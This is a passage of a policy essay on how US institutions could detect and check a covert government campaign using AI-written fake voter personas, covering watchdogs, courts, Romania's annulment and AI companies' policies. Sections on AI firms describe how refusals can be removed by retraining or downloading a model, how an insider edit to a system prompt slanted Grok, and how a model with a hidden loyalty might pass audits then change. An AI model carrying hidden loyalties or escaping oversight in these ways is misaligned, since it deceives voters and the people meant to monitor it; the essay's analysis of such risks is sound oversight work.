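| Whistleblowers | They already know | No, if they work for the government | Yes | Disclose it |
| Press | From a leak or its own research | Yes | Yes | Publish |
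| Opposition | From a tip | Yes | Yes | Tell voters, sue |

### Watchdogs inside the executive

Each large federal department has an inspector general, who audits it from the inside. Unlike a journalist or opposition politician, the Labor Department's inspector general could read the AI contract, demand the account's records and question the official who shared the account.

But the president can dismiss inspectors general. Trump fired 17 of them on the fifth day of his second term, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called the violation "obvious" but refused to reinstate them, Government Executive (2025) reports. According to PYMNTS, she reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and fire them again. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*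 (2025) reports that she also did not consider losing 30 days of work irreparable harm. On that reasoning, the notice rule protects an inspector general for about a month.

The inspectors general who remain have fewer staff. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The administration also held back funding for the council that coordinates their work (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*).

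The Labor Department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, is a former Republican congressman. In October 2026 the newsletter Power & Principle reported that he was under investigation for possible political activity on the job, and criticised an August speech in which he urged people to vote Republican. The newsletter's author, Mark Greenblatt, is one of the inspectors general Trump fired. Nobody has yet found that D'Esposito broke the law, but an official with a complaint about the president's aides might hesitate to take it to him.

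The agency investigating D'Esposito, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), enforces the Hatch Act and protects federal whistleblowers. It has acted against a sitting administration before. In September 2024, two months before the presidential election, OSC said that President Biden's Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, had broken the Act (*OSC Announces Hatch Act Enforcement Decisions*, 2024).

Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A judge ruled the firing illegal (Fortune, 2025), but an appeals court let it take effect within days and Dellinger dropped the case. Charles Baldis, a former Republican Senate aide, has led the office since spring 2025, and the Senate confirmed him in August 2026.

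OSC's record since then is mixed. Government Executive's *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (2026) describes a complaint from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). CREW said that OSC had open investigations into six senior officials and that five of the investigations had lasted more than ten months. The remarks at issue were public, so investigators didn't have to identify the speakers. On the day CREW complained, OSC announced it was seeking to discipline two federal employees who had run for partisan office. One worked for the Postal Service, according to OSC's *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (2026).

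OSC took one day to close another case, a complaint about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's speech at a campaign rally. The Steady State, the group of former national security officials that filed the complaint, then requested the case file. It reported that 99 of the 102 pages it received were its own complaint (The Steady State, 2026, *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint*). OSC might have thought the case was simple, since its letter said that the government had been repaid part of the travel costs, but the file contained no analysis that would let an outsider check this.

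### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress used to let the president remove many officials only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, struck down that limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. Trump had fired two of its Democratic members because their service did not fit his priorities. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises executive power, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC.

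The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day. The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly fire lower officers appointed by department heads. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, thinks the ruling's broad language might also weaken ordinary civil servants' protections, though other precedents still support those protections.

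The majority argued that the president's power to remove officials keeps them accountable to the president, and the president accountable to the people. This is a serious argument about unelected agencies, but it is weaker for covert persuasion, which deceives the people who are supposed to hold the president accountable.

Congress can still require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or votes from both parties, before it acts, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. These measures could stop a captured agency from abusing its powers, but they couldn't make it investigate the president's aides.

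### Prosecutors, immunity and pardons

The Justice Department answers to the president, and even an honest department would move slowly. By custom, it avoids public steps in politically sensitive cases during the last 60 days before an election, when aides running a covert campaign would be busiest. It also holds that nobody can indict a sitting president.

A president might still be immune from prosecution after leaving office. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers, such as the pardon. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the case would not intrude on the work of the presidency. They have no immunity for unofficial acts.

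The president's lawyers would say that giving orders to the Labor Department is an official act. Prosecutors would reply that a president who invents voters to win twenty seats is acting as a party leader, a role the Court accepted that presidents sometimes take. The prosecutors' argument seems better, but two rules would make it harder to win. Courts may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and the motive is most of what makes this campaign a crime. Prosecutors also can't use official acts as evidence in a trial about unofficial ones, so a jury might never hear about the president's instructions to the department.

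The immunity covers only the president, so a later government could prosecute the aides unless the president had pardoned them. Presidents can pardon people before they are charged but not before they commit the crime, so the aides would have to break the law on the promise of a pardon. In November 2025 Trump pardoned Rudy Giuliani, Mark Meadows and dozens of others over their efforts to overturn the 2020 election, although the best known of them faced no federal charges.

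A presidential pardon doesn't cover state crimes, and a pardoned aide can no longer refuse to testify on the ground that the answers might lead to a federal conviction. A congressional committee whose leaders were willing to ask could therefore learn more from a pardoned aide than from one who still feared prison.

### Congress and its auditor

Congress can subpoena the Labor Department's records, but usually only if the majority party agrees, which here is the president's party. Opposition members can still write letters and hold press conferences. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress normally has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute.

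GAO, Congress's auditor, is more independent because the president can't fire its head, but it has trouble getting information. It spent 18 months auditing how DOGE, the cost-cutting team, handled personal data at federal agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it at all.

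When the Department of Homeland Security ignored repeated questions about frozen funds, GAO still reached a conclusion by using sworn testimony, court cases and public spending data. It could do so because halting a spending programme leaves public traces. The nurse's account leaves hardly any, because neither her posts nor the Labor Department's invoices show who runs it.

GAO also receives formal requests for legal decisions from fewer people than it used to, according to a count by Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues (2026) in *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law*. Agencies once asked regularly whether planned spending was legal, partly to protect their staff from liability, but none had asked under the second Trump administration by July 2026. Members of Congress now request decisions only about presidents of the other party, which makes it easier for those presidents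 to dismiss the decisions as partisan.

### How the shutdown cases ended

The government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 tested several of these checks at once. Many agencies blamed Democrats for it on their websites. Education Department officials also replaced furloughed employees' automatic email replies with a first-person message blaming "Democrat Senators."

The employees had already set up neutral replies. Connecticut Public's *Judge says Education Dept. partisan out-of-office emails violated First Amendment* reports that they didn't write the new message and nobody had told them about it. Education Week (2025) reports that their union worried they could face discipline for it under the Hatch Act. Democracy Forward's *Potential violations of the Hatch Act* (2025) records that on October 6, after the union sued, the department changed "I am currently in furlough status" to "The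 Department employee you have contacted is currently in furlough status."

Despite the rewording, Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on November 7 that the department had violated the employees' First Amendment rights. He wrote that it had no "legitimate need" to put partisan speech in their messages (quoted in Education Week, 2025). Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the union, reports in *Court Rules Trump-Vance Administration Violated Federal Workers’ First Amendment Rights* that he ordered the department to restore the employees' own replies and permanently barred it from forcing such messages on them. The ruling took just over five weeks, which is fast for a federal court, but it came only five days before the shutdown ended.

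The complaints to OSC moved more slowly. Public Citizen filed 11 in the first days, but the shutdown had sent OSC's Hatch Act staff home and closed the board that hears its cases (Cronkite News (2025)). Garcia (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, also asked OSC to investigate. Almost a year later, in September 2026, OSC decided not to discipline the agencies, though it warned them against "derogatory" messaging (Newhouse (2026), *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*). GAO does not appear to have published a decision on the lawmakers' request to investigate under the propaganda rider.

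So the only quick remedy was an independent judge's order, issued after people with a clear injury sued. The plaintiffs could see the message, knew it had replaced their own, and knew which department had replaced it. The order protected their right not to speak for the administration. It gave no remedy to the people who received the emails, and the department remained free to blame Democrats in its own name.

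### Who could sue over an invented nurse?

If the Education Department had invented an employee and sent the same message in her name, it would not have interfered with any real employee's speech. The president's campaign has the same advantage against lawsuits, because anyone who sued would need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to challenge a sitting government in court when its influence is indirect. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. Although they had obtained thousands of pages of government emails, the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to seek an order against the officials, because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms'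 own policies, had caused particular restrictions or was likely to cause more.

A voter who argued with the nurse would face a similar problem. He could say she deceived him but would have trouble saying she changed his vote, and a court might see his claim as a general complaint about misgovernment, shared by every voter in the district.

The opposition candidate has a better case. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, decided in January 2026, the Supreme Court held that candidates can challenge the rules for counting votes in their own races. A secret government campaign against a candidate seems to injure that candidate at least as directly as an unlawful counting rule would. The candidate also avoids part of the difficulty in *Murthy*, because officials run the nurse's account themselves and the harm doesn't depend on a platform's decision.

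The candidate would still need evidence that officials were behind the accounts. Courts don't let people sue the government on suspicion so that they can search its files for proof. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their calls. The propaganda ban also doesn't expressly give private citizens a right to sue. The candidate could probably get a hearing within days with a leaked record from the Labor Department's account, but probably not with only a list of suspicious-looking nurse accounts.

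### States, where the president has less power

State prosecutors are the most promising alternative to the Justice Department. They don't work for the president, and a presidential pardon can't undo their cases. With a state judge's approval, they can also make a platform hand over account records.

They would need a state crime to investigate. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes, and the nurse fits that description well. But states generally can't regulate the federal government. Federal officials also have some immunity from state charges over their official work, and the aides would claim that immunity. A federal appeals court rejected a related argument in 2023, when Mark Meadows, a former White House chief of staff, tried to move Georgia's election case against him to federal court. The judges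 said his official duties did not include working for a political campaign.

Relations between state and federal investigators can also turn hostile. In January 2026, FBI agents searched an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, and took ballots from the 2020 election. A county official who saw that might hesitate to accuse the president's office of wrongdoing.

### Whistleblowers and the press

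A Labor Department technician who noticed strange traffic on the AI account could report it to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. Federal law protects most civil servants from retaliation for disclosing illegal conduct. They can also go to the press if the information isn't classified and no statute forbids its release.

Whistleblower protection is weakest for the people who would know most. It excludes many political and policy-making jobs, including those the aides hold. Intelligence officers have a separate system that mainly sends complaints through inspectors general to Congress. Employees of the AI company could use the law protecting contractors' staff, which covers reports of wrongdoing to bodies such as Congress or GAO but not leaks to reporters. Civil servants who suffer retaliation usually have to seek help from OSC, whose head the president can dismiss.

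The best American precedent is the Ukraine affair of 2019. An intelligence officer complained that Trump had used his office to press Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress, with the Justice Department's support, but the inspector general told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed. The complaint became public about six weeks after the officer filed it.

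One insider and one independent inspector general were therefore enough to expose a secret use of presidential power more than a year before the vote. The House, under Democratic control, impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. He fired the inspector general a few months later. The next inspector general to receive such a complaint will know about the firing and might find a reason to call the complaint less urgent.

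Newspapers can publish a leak within hours, and American courts almost never stop them in advance. Publishing also gives the opposition, state prosecutors and other insiders information they can act on. But in 2025 the Justice Department dropped rules that had limited its power to seek journalists' records in leak investigations, so a technician deciding whether to call a newspaper has to consider the risk of being identified through those records.

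### Is the United States hard to capture?

No president controls all of these people, which is grounds for optimism. Federal judges serve for life, thousands of state and local offices run elections, and the opposition has a strong incentive to look for wrongdoing. During the shutdown, the Homeland Security secretary recorded a video blaming Democrats for airport delays, and some airports refused to play it. A president who wanted to silence everybody would have to prevail in many small disputes like this one at once.

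The pessimist can accept all of this and still point out that the airports had seen the video. A national vote is hard to falsify because the states run elections, but the president's aides don't tamper with ballots. They campaign on social media, where county clerks have no authority.

The two views differ on whether the checks are independent. If ten checks each have an independent 20% chance of discovering the campaign, the chance that all ten miss it is only about 11% (0.8^10). But if all ten depend on the same technician coming forward, and there is a 20% chance that he does, they miss it 80% of the time. The real chance is probably between these figures, since a platform or a researcher could find part of the network without him, but adding watchdogs helps much less than it seems to if they all depend on the same disclosure.

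### Romania and the danger of annulment

If the campaign came to light just after the vote, one remedy would be to hold the election again. Romania tried this in 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. President Klaus Iohannis then released intelligence files that described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu, along with undeclared payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on December 6, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad had already started voting.

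Annulment took away the benefit of the campaign before anybody took office, which few other remedies can do. But the court had confirmed the first-round result only four days earlier, and the files suggested Russian involvement without proving it. Later that month, Romanian journalists reported that tax investigators had traced the money for one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party said it had paid for a different message. If the report is right, a governing party funded part of what looked like a foreign operation, whether or not anyone in the party meant to help Georgescu.

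The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. Iohannis, whose term should have ended in December 2024, stayed in office until he resigned in February. Officials barred Georgescu from the new election, and Nicușor Dan, a pro-European mayor, won it in May.

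His extra weeks in power show why the remedy is dangerous. A president who loses an election could produce intelligence that fake accounts supported the opposition, ask a friendly court to cancel the result, and remain in office until another vote is held. The intelligence might even be accurate, because with enough bots online, some will nearly always support the winner.

A court could guard against cancelling an election without good reason by requiring public evidence that the campaign changed the result. Hardly anyone could ever provide that evidence for covert persuasion, because its effect on votes is so hard to measure. But a lower standard would let courts cancel elections because of campaigns that had no effect. The most workable rule might be to require proof of who ran the accounts and how many voters they reached, compared with the margin of victory, though judges would still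 have to guess how many votes the campaign changed.

No U.S. court can cancel a presidential election, as Romania's Constitutional Court can, but some states can order a new vote for Congress. In 2019 North Carolina's election board refused to certify a Republican's apparent 905-vote win in a House race because an operative working for his campaign had illegally collected absentee ballots. Investigators in that case could question witnesses and examine mishandled ballots. In the president's twenty districts, every ballot would be genuine, so a state board might have no legal ground to act. The Constitution makes the House the final judge of its members' elections, and winning those districts would have given the president's party control of the House.

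## AI companies and platforms as a check

The AI company whose model writes the nurse's posts and the platforms that publish them could each see part of the aides' campaign directly, while courts and auditors would have to hear about it from somebody else. These private companies could also close an account without a judge's permission.

An AI company can forbid covert influence campaigns in its contract, train the model to refuse to help with them, and monitor customers' use of the service. Social media platforms can remove the campaign's fake accounts. How well these checks work depends largely on where the model runs.

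| Check | Ordinary customer | Government on a classified network | Government with its own copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can close the account | The company may never learn of a breach | The same, and a freely downloadable model may need no contract |
| Trained refusals | They usually work | They may be weaker, if officials negotiate a special version | Officials can retrain the model |
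| Usage monitoring | The company looks for abuse | Depends on who runs the system | The company sees nothing |
| Removal of fake accounts | The platform can act | The platform can act | The platform can act |

### What the companies forbid

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to November 12, 2026 prohibits almost every part of the president's campaign. Customers may not run fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", hide who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, or use deception to discourage voting. Anthropic no longer bans all campaign content, so the policy leaves room for open campaigning. In 2025 it replaced that blanket ban with one on deceptive or disruptive political uses.

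OpenAI has similar rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says the company won't allow anyone to use them for manipulation at scale or for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI also bans covert influence operations and fake social media profiles, according to ConductAtlas.

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, points out that this document requires Claude to refuse requests that would "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when they come from Anthropic. But Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* that it is for general-access models and that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a critical essay, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and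 could rewrite it at any time. Anthropic could therefore remove Claude's duty to refuse such requests from the company.

Governments can also negotiate exceptions. Anthropic's policy lets it adjust the restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a support page from December 2025, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example and said the ban on disinformation campaigns would stay. The exceptions clause in the current policy doesn't repeat that promise. Anthropic said it would consider how much independent and democratic oversight an agency has. That is a sensible test, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in approving the agencies it would be assessing.

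Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models without the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

### Refusing the work, or noticing it

Trained refusal is the only one of these checks that stays with the model wherever it is deployed. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which a user tries, step by step, to set up an influence operation. Two Anthropic models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, two of them completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still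 need substantial human direction in practice.

The gap between those results suggests that a customer who obtained a version without refusals would have a much more useful tool. But a model that scores 94% still fails in 6 conversations out of 100, so Anthropic also uses software to flag suspicious activity and investigators to follow it up. On an ordinary commercial account, these checks might catch a benefits service posing as thousands of local residents.

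Anthropic sees far less of what happens on military systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon, sets out the undisputed facts. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security agencies, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. It also can't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit". If a military unit used Claude Gov to run fake voters, Anthropic would probably learn of it from press reports.

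OpenAI says it kept more control. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon reaches OpenAI's models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the safety software, and employees with security clearances take part. OpenAI can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. This arrangement gives OpenAI a reasonable chance of noticing fake voters.

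It is less clear what OpenAI would do next. Its three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, but don't mention elections. Otherwise the Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", which The Decoder says leaves a lot of leeway. Running fake voter personas would be unlawful, since Congress has banned domestic propaganda by the Defense Department. However, the department's lawyers would be the first to decide whether a particular project counted as propaganda, and an OpenAI employee who disagreed couldn't take classified evidence to a reporter.

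The president's aides use a civilian department's account, which probably exposes them more than a classified network would. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That was right for a health agency, but aides who had borrowed an account to invent voters wouldn't want to explain their purpose to the supplier.

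If officials run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company can question how they use it, so the platforms are the only private check left.

### What platforms can still see

A classified network hides the aides' instructions, but voters still have to be able to see the nurse's posts. A platform therefore has much the same evidence whichever model the government uses, and it can remove her account without proving who runs it. IntelEye reported that it got only a tenth of the accounts it bought to work. Platform defences may be part of the reason, though some of the accounts could have been faulty.

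Platforms also have reasons to avoid a fight with the government. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 after years of Republican complaints about censorship, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, echoed those complaints, according to an opinion article in The New Republic. Meta still removes fake accounts, but the president's accounts would look like ordinary supporters, so removing 5,000 of them before an election would invite the same complaints.

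Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which supplies AI to the Pentagon. Nothing suggests that he has used the two companies to help a covert government campaign. But if a government running such a campaign bought its AI model from the owner of the platform it posted on, two of the private checks would depend on one person.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused a US government demand concerning limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government punished it. The dispute is the best evidence of what a company risks by refusing the government, although it did not involve elections.

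In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* gives the deadline as 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It isn't clear whether the restrictions it gave up included its ban on disinformation campaigns.

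On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. He also pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

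The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that "we are very close here".

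Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the ban on contractors and the government-wide ban. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company.

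On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for regulating AI. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's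 Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company that refused to help the president's aides would have a stronger legal case than Anthropic, because the aides' request would be illegal. But officials could punish the company without mentioning the fake voters. They could demand "all lawful uses", as Hegseth did, and say they no longer trusted a supplier that objected.

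### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument is partly practical. A senior official told Axios that the boundaries of Anthropic's two exceptions were unclear, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use separately or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. The appeals court noted that restrictions on Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority took seriously the danger that a model might shut down during a military operation.

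The government also appeals to democracy, arguing that voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

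Anthropic didn't claim the right to make military decisions, but Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance by AI may be legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology. A company that knows how its product fails has good reason to restrict its use. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic for its opinions.

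Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in Security Management, thinks Congress should have passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argues that Anthropic would then probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military.

Congress has already limited covert government persuasion at home. A contract clause forbidding the government to pose as American voters wouldn't prohibit anything it may lawfully do, so the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic's terms wouldn't apply. The democratic argument for deferring to elected officials is also weaker here, because it depends on voters being able to remove them, which the fake accounts are meant to prevent. Someone would still have to be able to detect a breach, and Anthropic can't do that on Claude Gov.

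### When the company is the danger

An AI company that can refuse to help a government can also choose to help it, or pursue its own politics. Millions of people use the same few chatbots, so anyone who secretly changed the answers could reach voters without fake accounts. In the stealth field experiment, a slanted chatbot had little effect, partly because users seldom raised the subject. But some voters now raise it themselves. The New Republic describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which fit his values. A woman in Los Angeles County asked it whom to vote for. Nobody knows how many people do this, but their questions create opportunities for a slanted chatbot to influence them that were rare in the experiment.

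The simplest way to slant a chatbot is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. One employee with the right access could do this. In July 2025 the fact-checkers at PolitiFact listed four occasions when xAI's chatbot, Grok, had changed in line with Musk's beliefs. In one, an edit to the prompt told Grok not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. All four became public, which suggests crude slanting is hard to hide. A subtler slant might last longer, since users who spot a biased answer may take it for an ordinary mistake.

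An insider could also train the slant into the model, which would leave no written instruction for users to find. This takes more skill, and Forethought judged it hard to do unnoticed in a prominent model.

Officials can push companies in the same direction. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which bars agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". Some evidence supports the order's concern about bias. Researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' answers to political questions, and the raters, including Democrats, thought nearly every major model leaned left. A government can reasonably object to using a partisan assistant.

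But a perceived lean doesn't prove that anyone intended it. In the same study, xAI's models came across as the second most left-leaning among eight companies' models, despite Musk's efforts to steer Grok toward his own views. The New Republic's writer attributes the lean to the mix of text that models learn from.

Critics mainly object that the standard is too vague. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, argued that the order works as a standing threat, because companies unsure of its meaning will over-comply rather than risk violating it. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company might prefer to maintain one version of its model, and changes made to please officials would then reach the public too.

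In a July 2026 proposal, the Federal Trade Commission suggested that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". A rule like that could help expose companies that secretly slant their chatbots on a government's behalf. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners who would enforce it, so they are unlikely to pursue a company whose chatbot secretly favours the president. The New Republic, which is openly hostile to the administration, points out that the proposal mentions xAI only once, to quote its advertising.

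State officials have also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. If officials secretly arrange for a company to change such answers to win votes, that is covert government persuasion. If the company guesses what officials want and changes the answers on its own, voters get the same slanted information, but there is no official instruction for an investigator to find.

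### Evaluators, logs, suppliers and audits

One proposed remedy is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator with an employee's access could read changes to the system prompt and ask why a benefits service was writing about a local election. This would work best against a rogue insider, but it would do little about Claude Gov, because an evaluator at Anthropic would know no more than Anthropic does. Evaluators would have to stay after a model's release, since an employee can change a system prompt at any time. They would also need the right to publish their findings without the company's approval.

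Logging would help more with government use. Claude Gov's risk scores show that a classified system can keep such a record, but only the government holds it. The system could send a sealed copy to a body outside the executive branch, such as a court, which would open it only with good cause. Then the president's aides couldn't destroy the evidence by deleting their own files. But a second archive of secret prompts would attract foreign spies. It would be safer to store a log of only which office used the model, how much and for what kind of task. That log could still show that an account meant for answering questions about benefits was used throughout October to write social media posts.

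Buying from several suppliers makes exclusive access less likely and lets voters compare one chatbot's answers with another's. But it also lets the government take a refused request to another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. If four companies each had an 80% chance of refusing an improper request, independently of one another, at least one would agree about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4). A legal ban that applied to every supplier would make it harder to find a willing one, though it wouldn't cover a model that officials had downloaded.

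Audits for hidden loyalties would check whether a model secretly serves one person or party. Outsiders can already do part of this work. Anthropic measures how evenly its models treat opposing political views, and it has published the questions and method so that others can repeat the test. Two of its models scored 95% and 96% in April 2026. But a model with a hidden loyalty might behave well during testing and change later, so auditors would also need to examine how the company trained it. Even a perfect audit would pass the model that the president's aides use, because that model has no secret loyalty and openly follows the instructions of whoever controls the account.

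## Why this differs from ordinary regulatory failure

Outside evaluators, usage logs and audits are normal ways to control an industry. They work when companies cause the harm and officials act once they learn about it. If the president's aides are running the covert campaign, some officials already know about it. Covert government persuasion is therefore arguably a different kind of problem from a badly regulated industry, and the usual remedy, a stronger regulator, may not help.

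### How regulation fails and recovers

A regulatory failure occurs when a body responsible for protecting the public from some harm doesn't do so. The best-known explanation is capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A limit on sugar imports may earn a producer millions while costing each shopper a few dollars a year, so only the producer lobbies. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve the word for cases where the industry deliberately pushes regulation away from the public interest, and complain that critics often allege capture without showing it.

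Regulators also fail without pressure from industry. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, answer comments and defend the result in court, which can take years. They often depend on companies for the facts they need. Even a good rule achieves little if the agency has few inspectors or can impose only small fines.

The Regulatory Review describes AI influence operations as an ordinary regulatory failure. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI-generated campaign material, and its authority doesn't reach foreign governments or private firms that run fake personas from abroad. The proposed remedies, which include requiring platforms to disclose more and AI-run accounts to carry labels, suit an operation that the government wants to stop.

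The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how people usually correct a regulatory failure. In April 2014 the city, then run by an emergency manager the governor had appointed, began drawing its water from the Flint River to save money. State environmental officials didn't require the treatment that stops old pipes from corroding, and lead got into the water. Residents complained for months about its colour and smell while officials told them it was safe.

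In 2015 a federal water expert's warning memo reached a reporter. Virginia Tech scientists then found high lead levels in people's homes, and a local paediatrician showed that more children had lead in their blood. The city returned to its old water supply in October 2015, and voters removed the mayor the next month. Residents later won a settlement of about $626 million, most of it from the state. The correction was slow and incomplete. Prosecutions of the former governor and other senior officials collapsed on procedural grounds, and the settlement could not undo the children's exposure to lead. But people could see that something was wrong, prove it, and punish somebody for it.

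### The argument for a difference in kind

The case that covert government persuasion is different has four premises:

1. The officials who should enforce the rules work for the people breaking them.
2. The people harmed don't know about it, so they don't object.
3. The harm is to elections, which voters use to correct other failures.
4. A government that wins this way gains power that makes its next abuse easier.

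If all four are true, the process that worked in Flint may never start. The public would see no sign of harm as obvious as brown water, investigators wouldn't look, and the officials would have deceived the voters who might remove them. A country would then need safeguards outside the executive before the first covert campaign, because it couldn't rely on learning from its mistakes.

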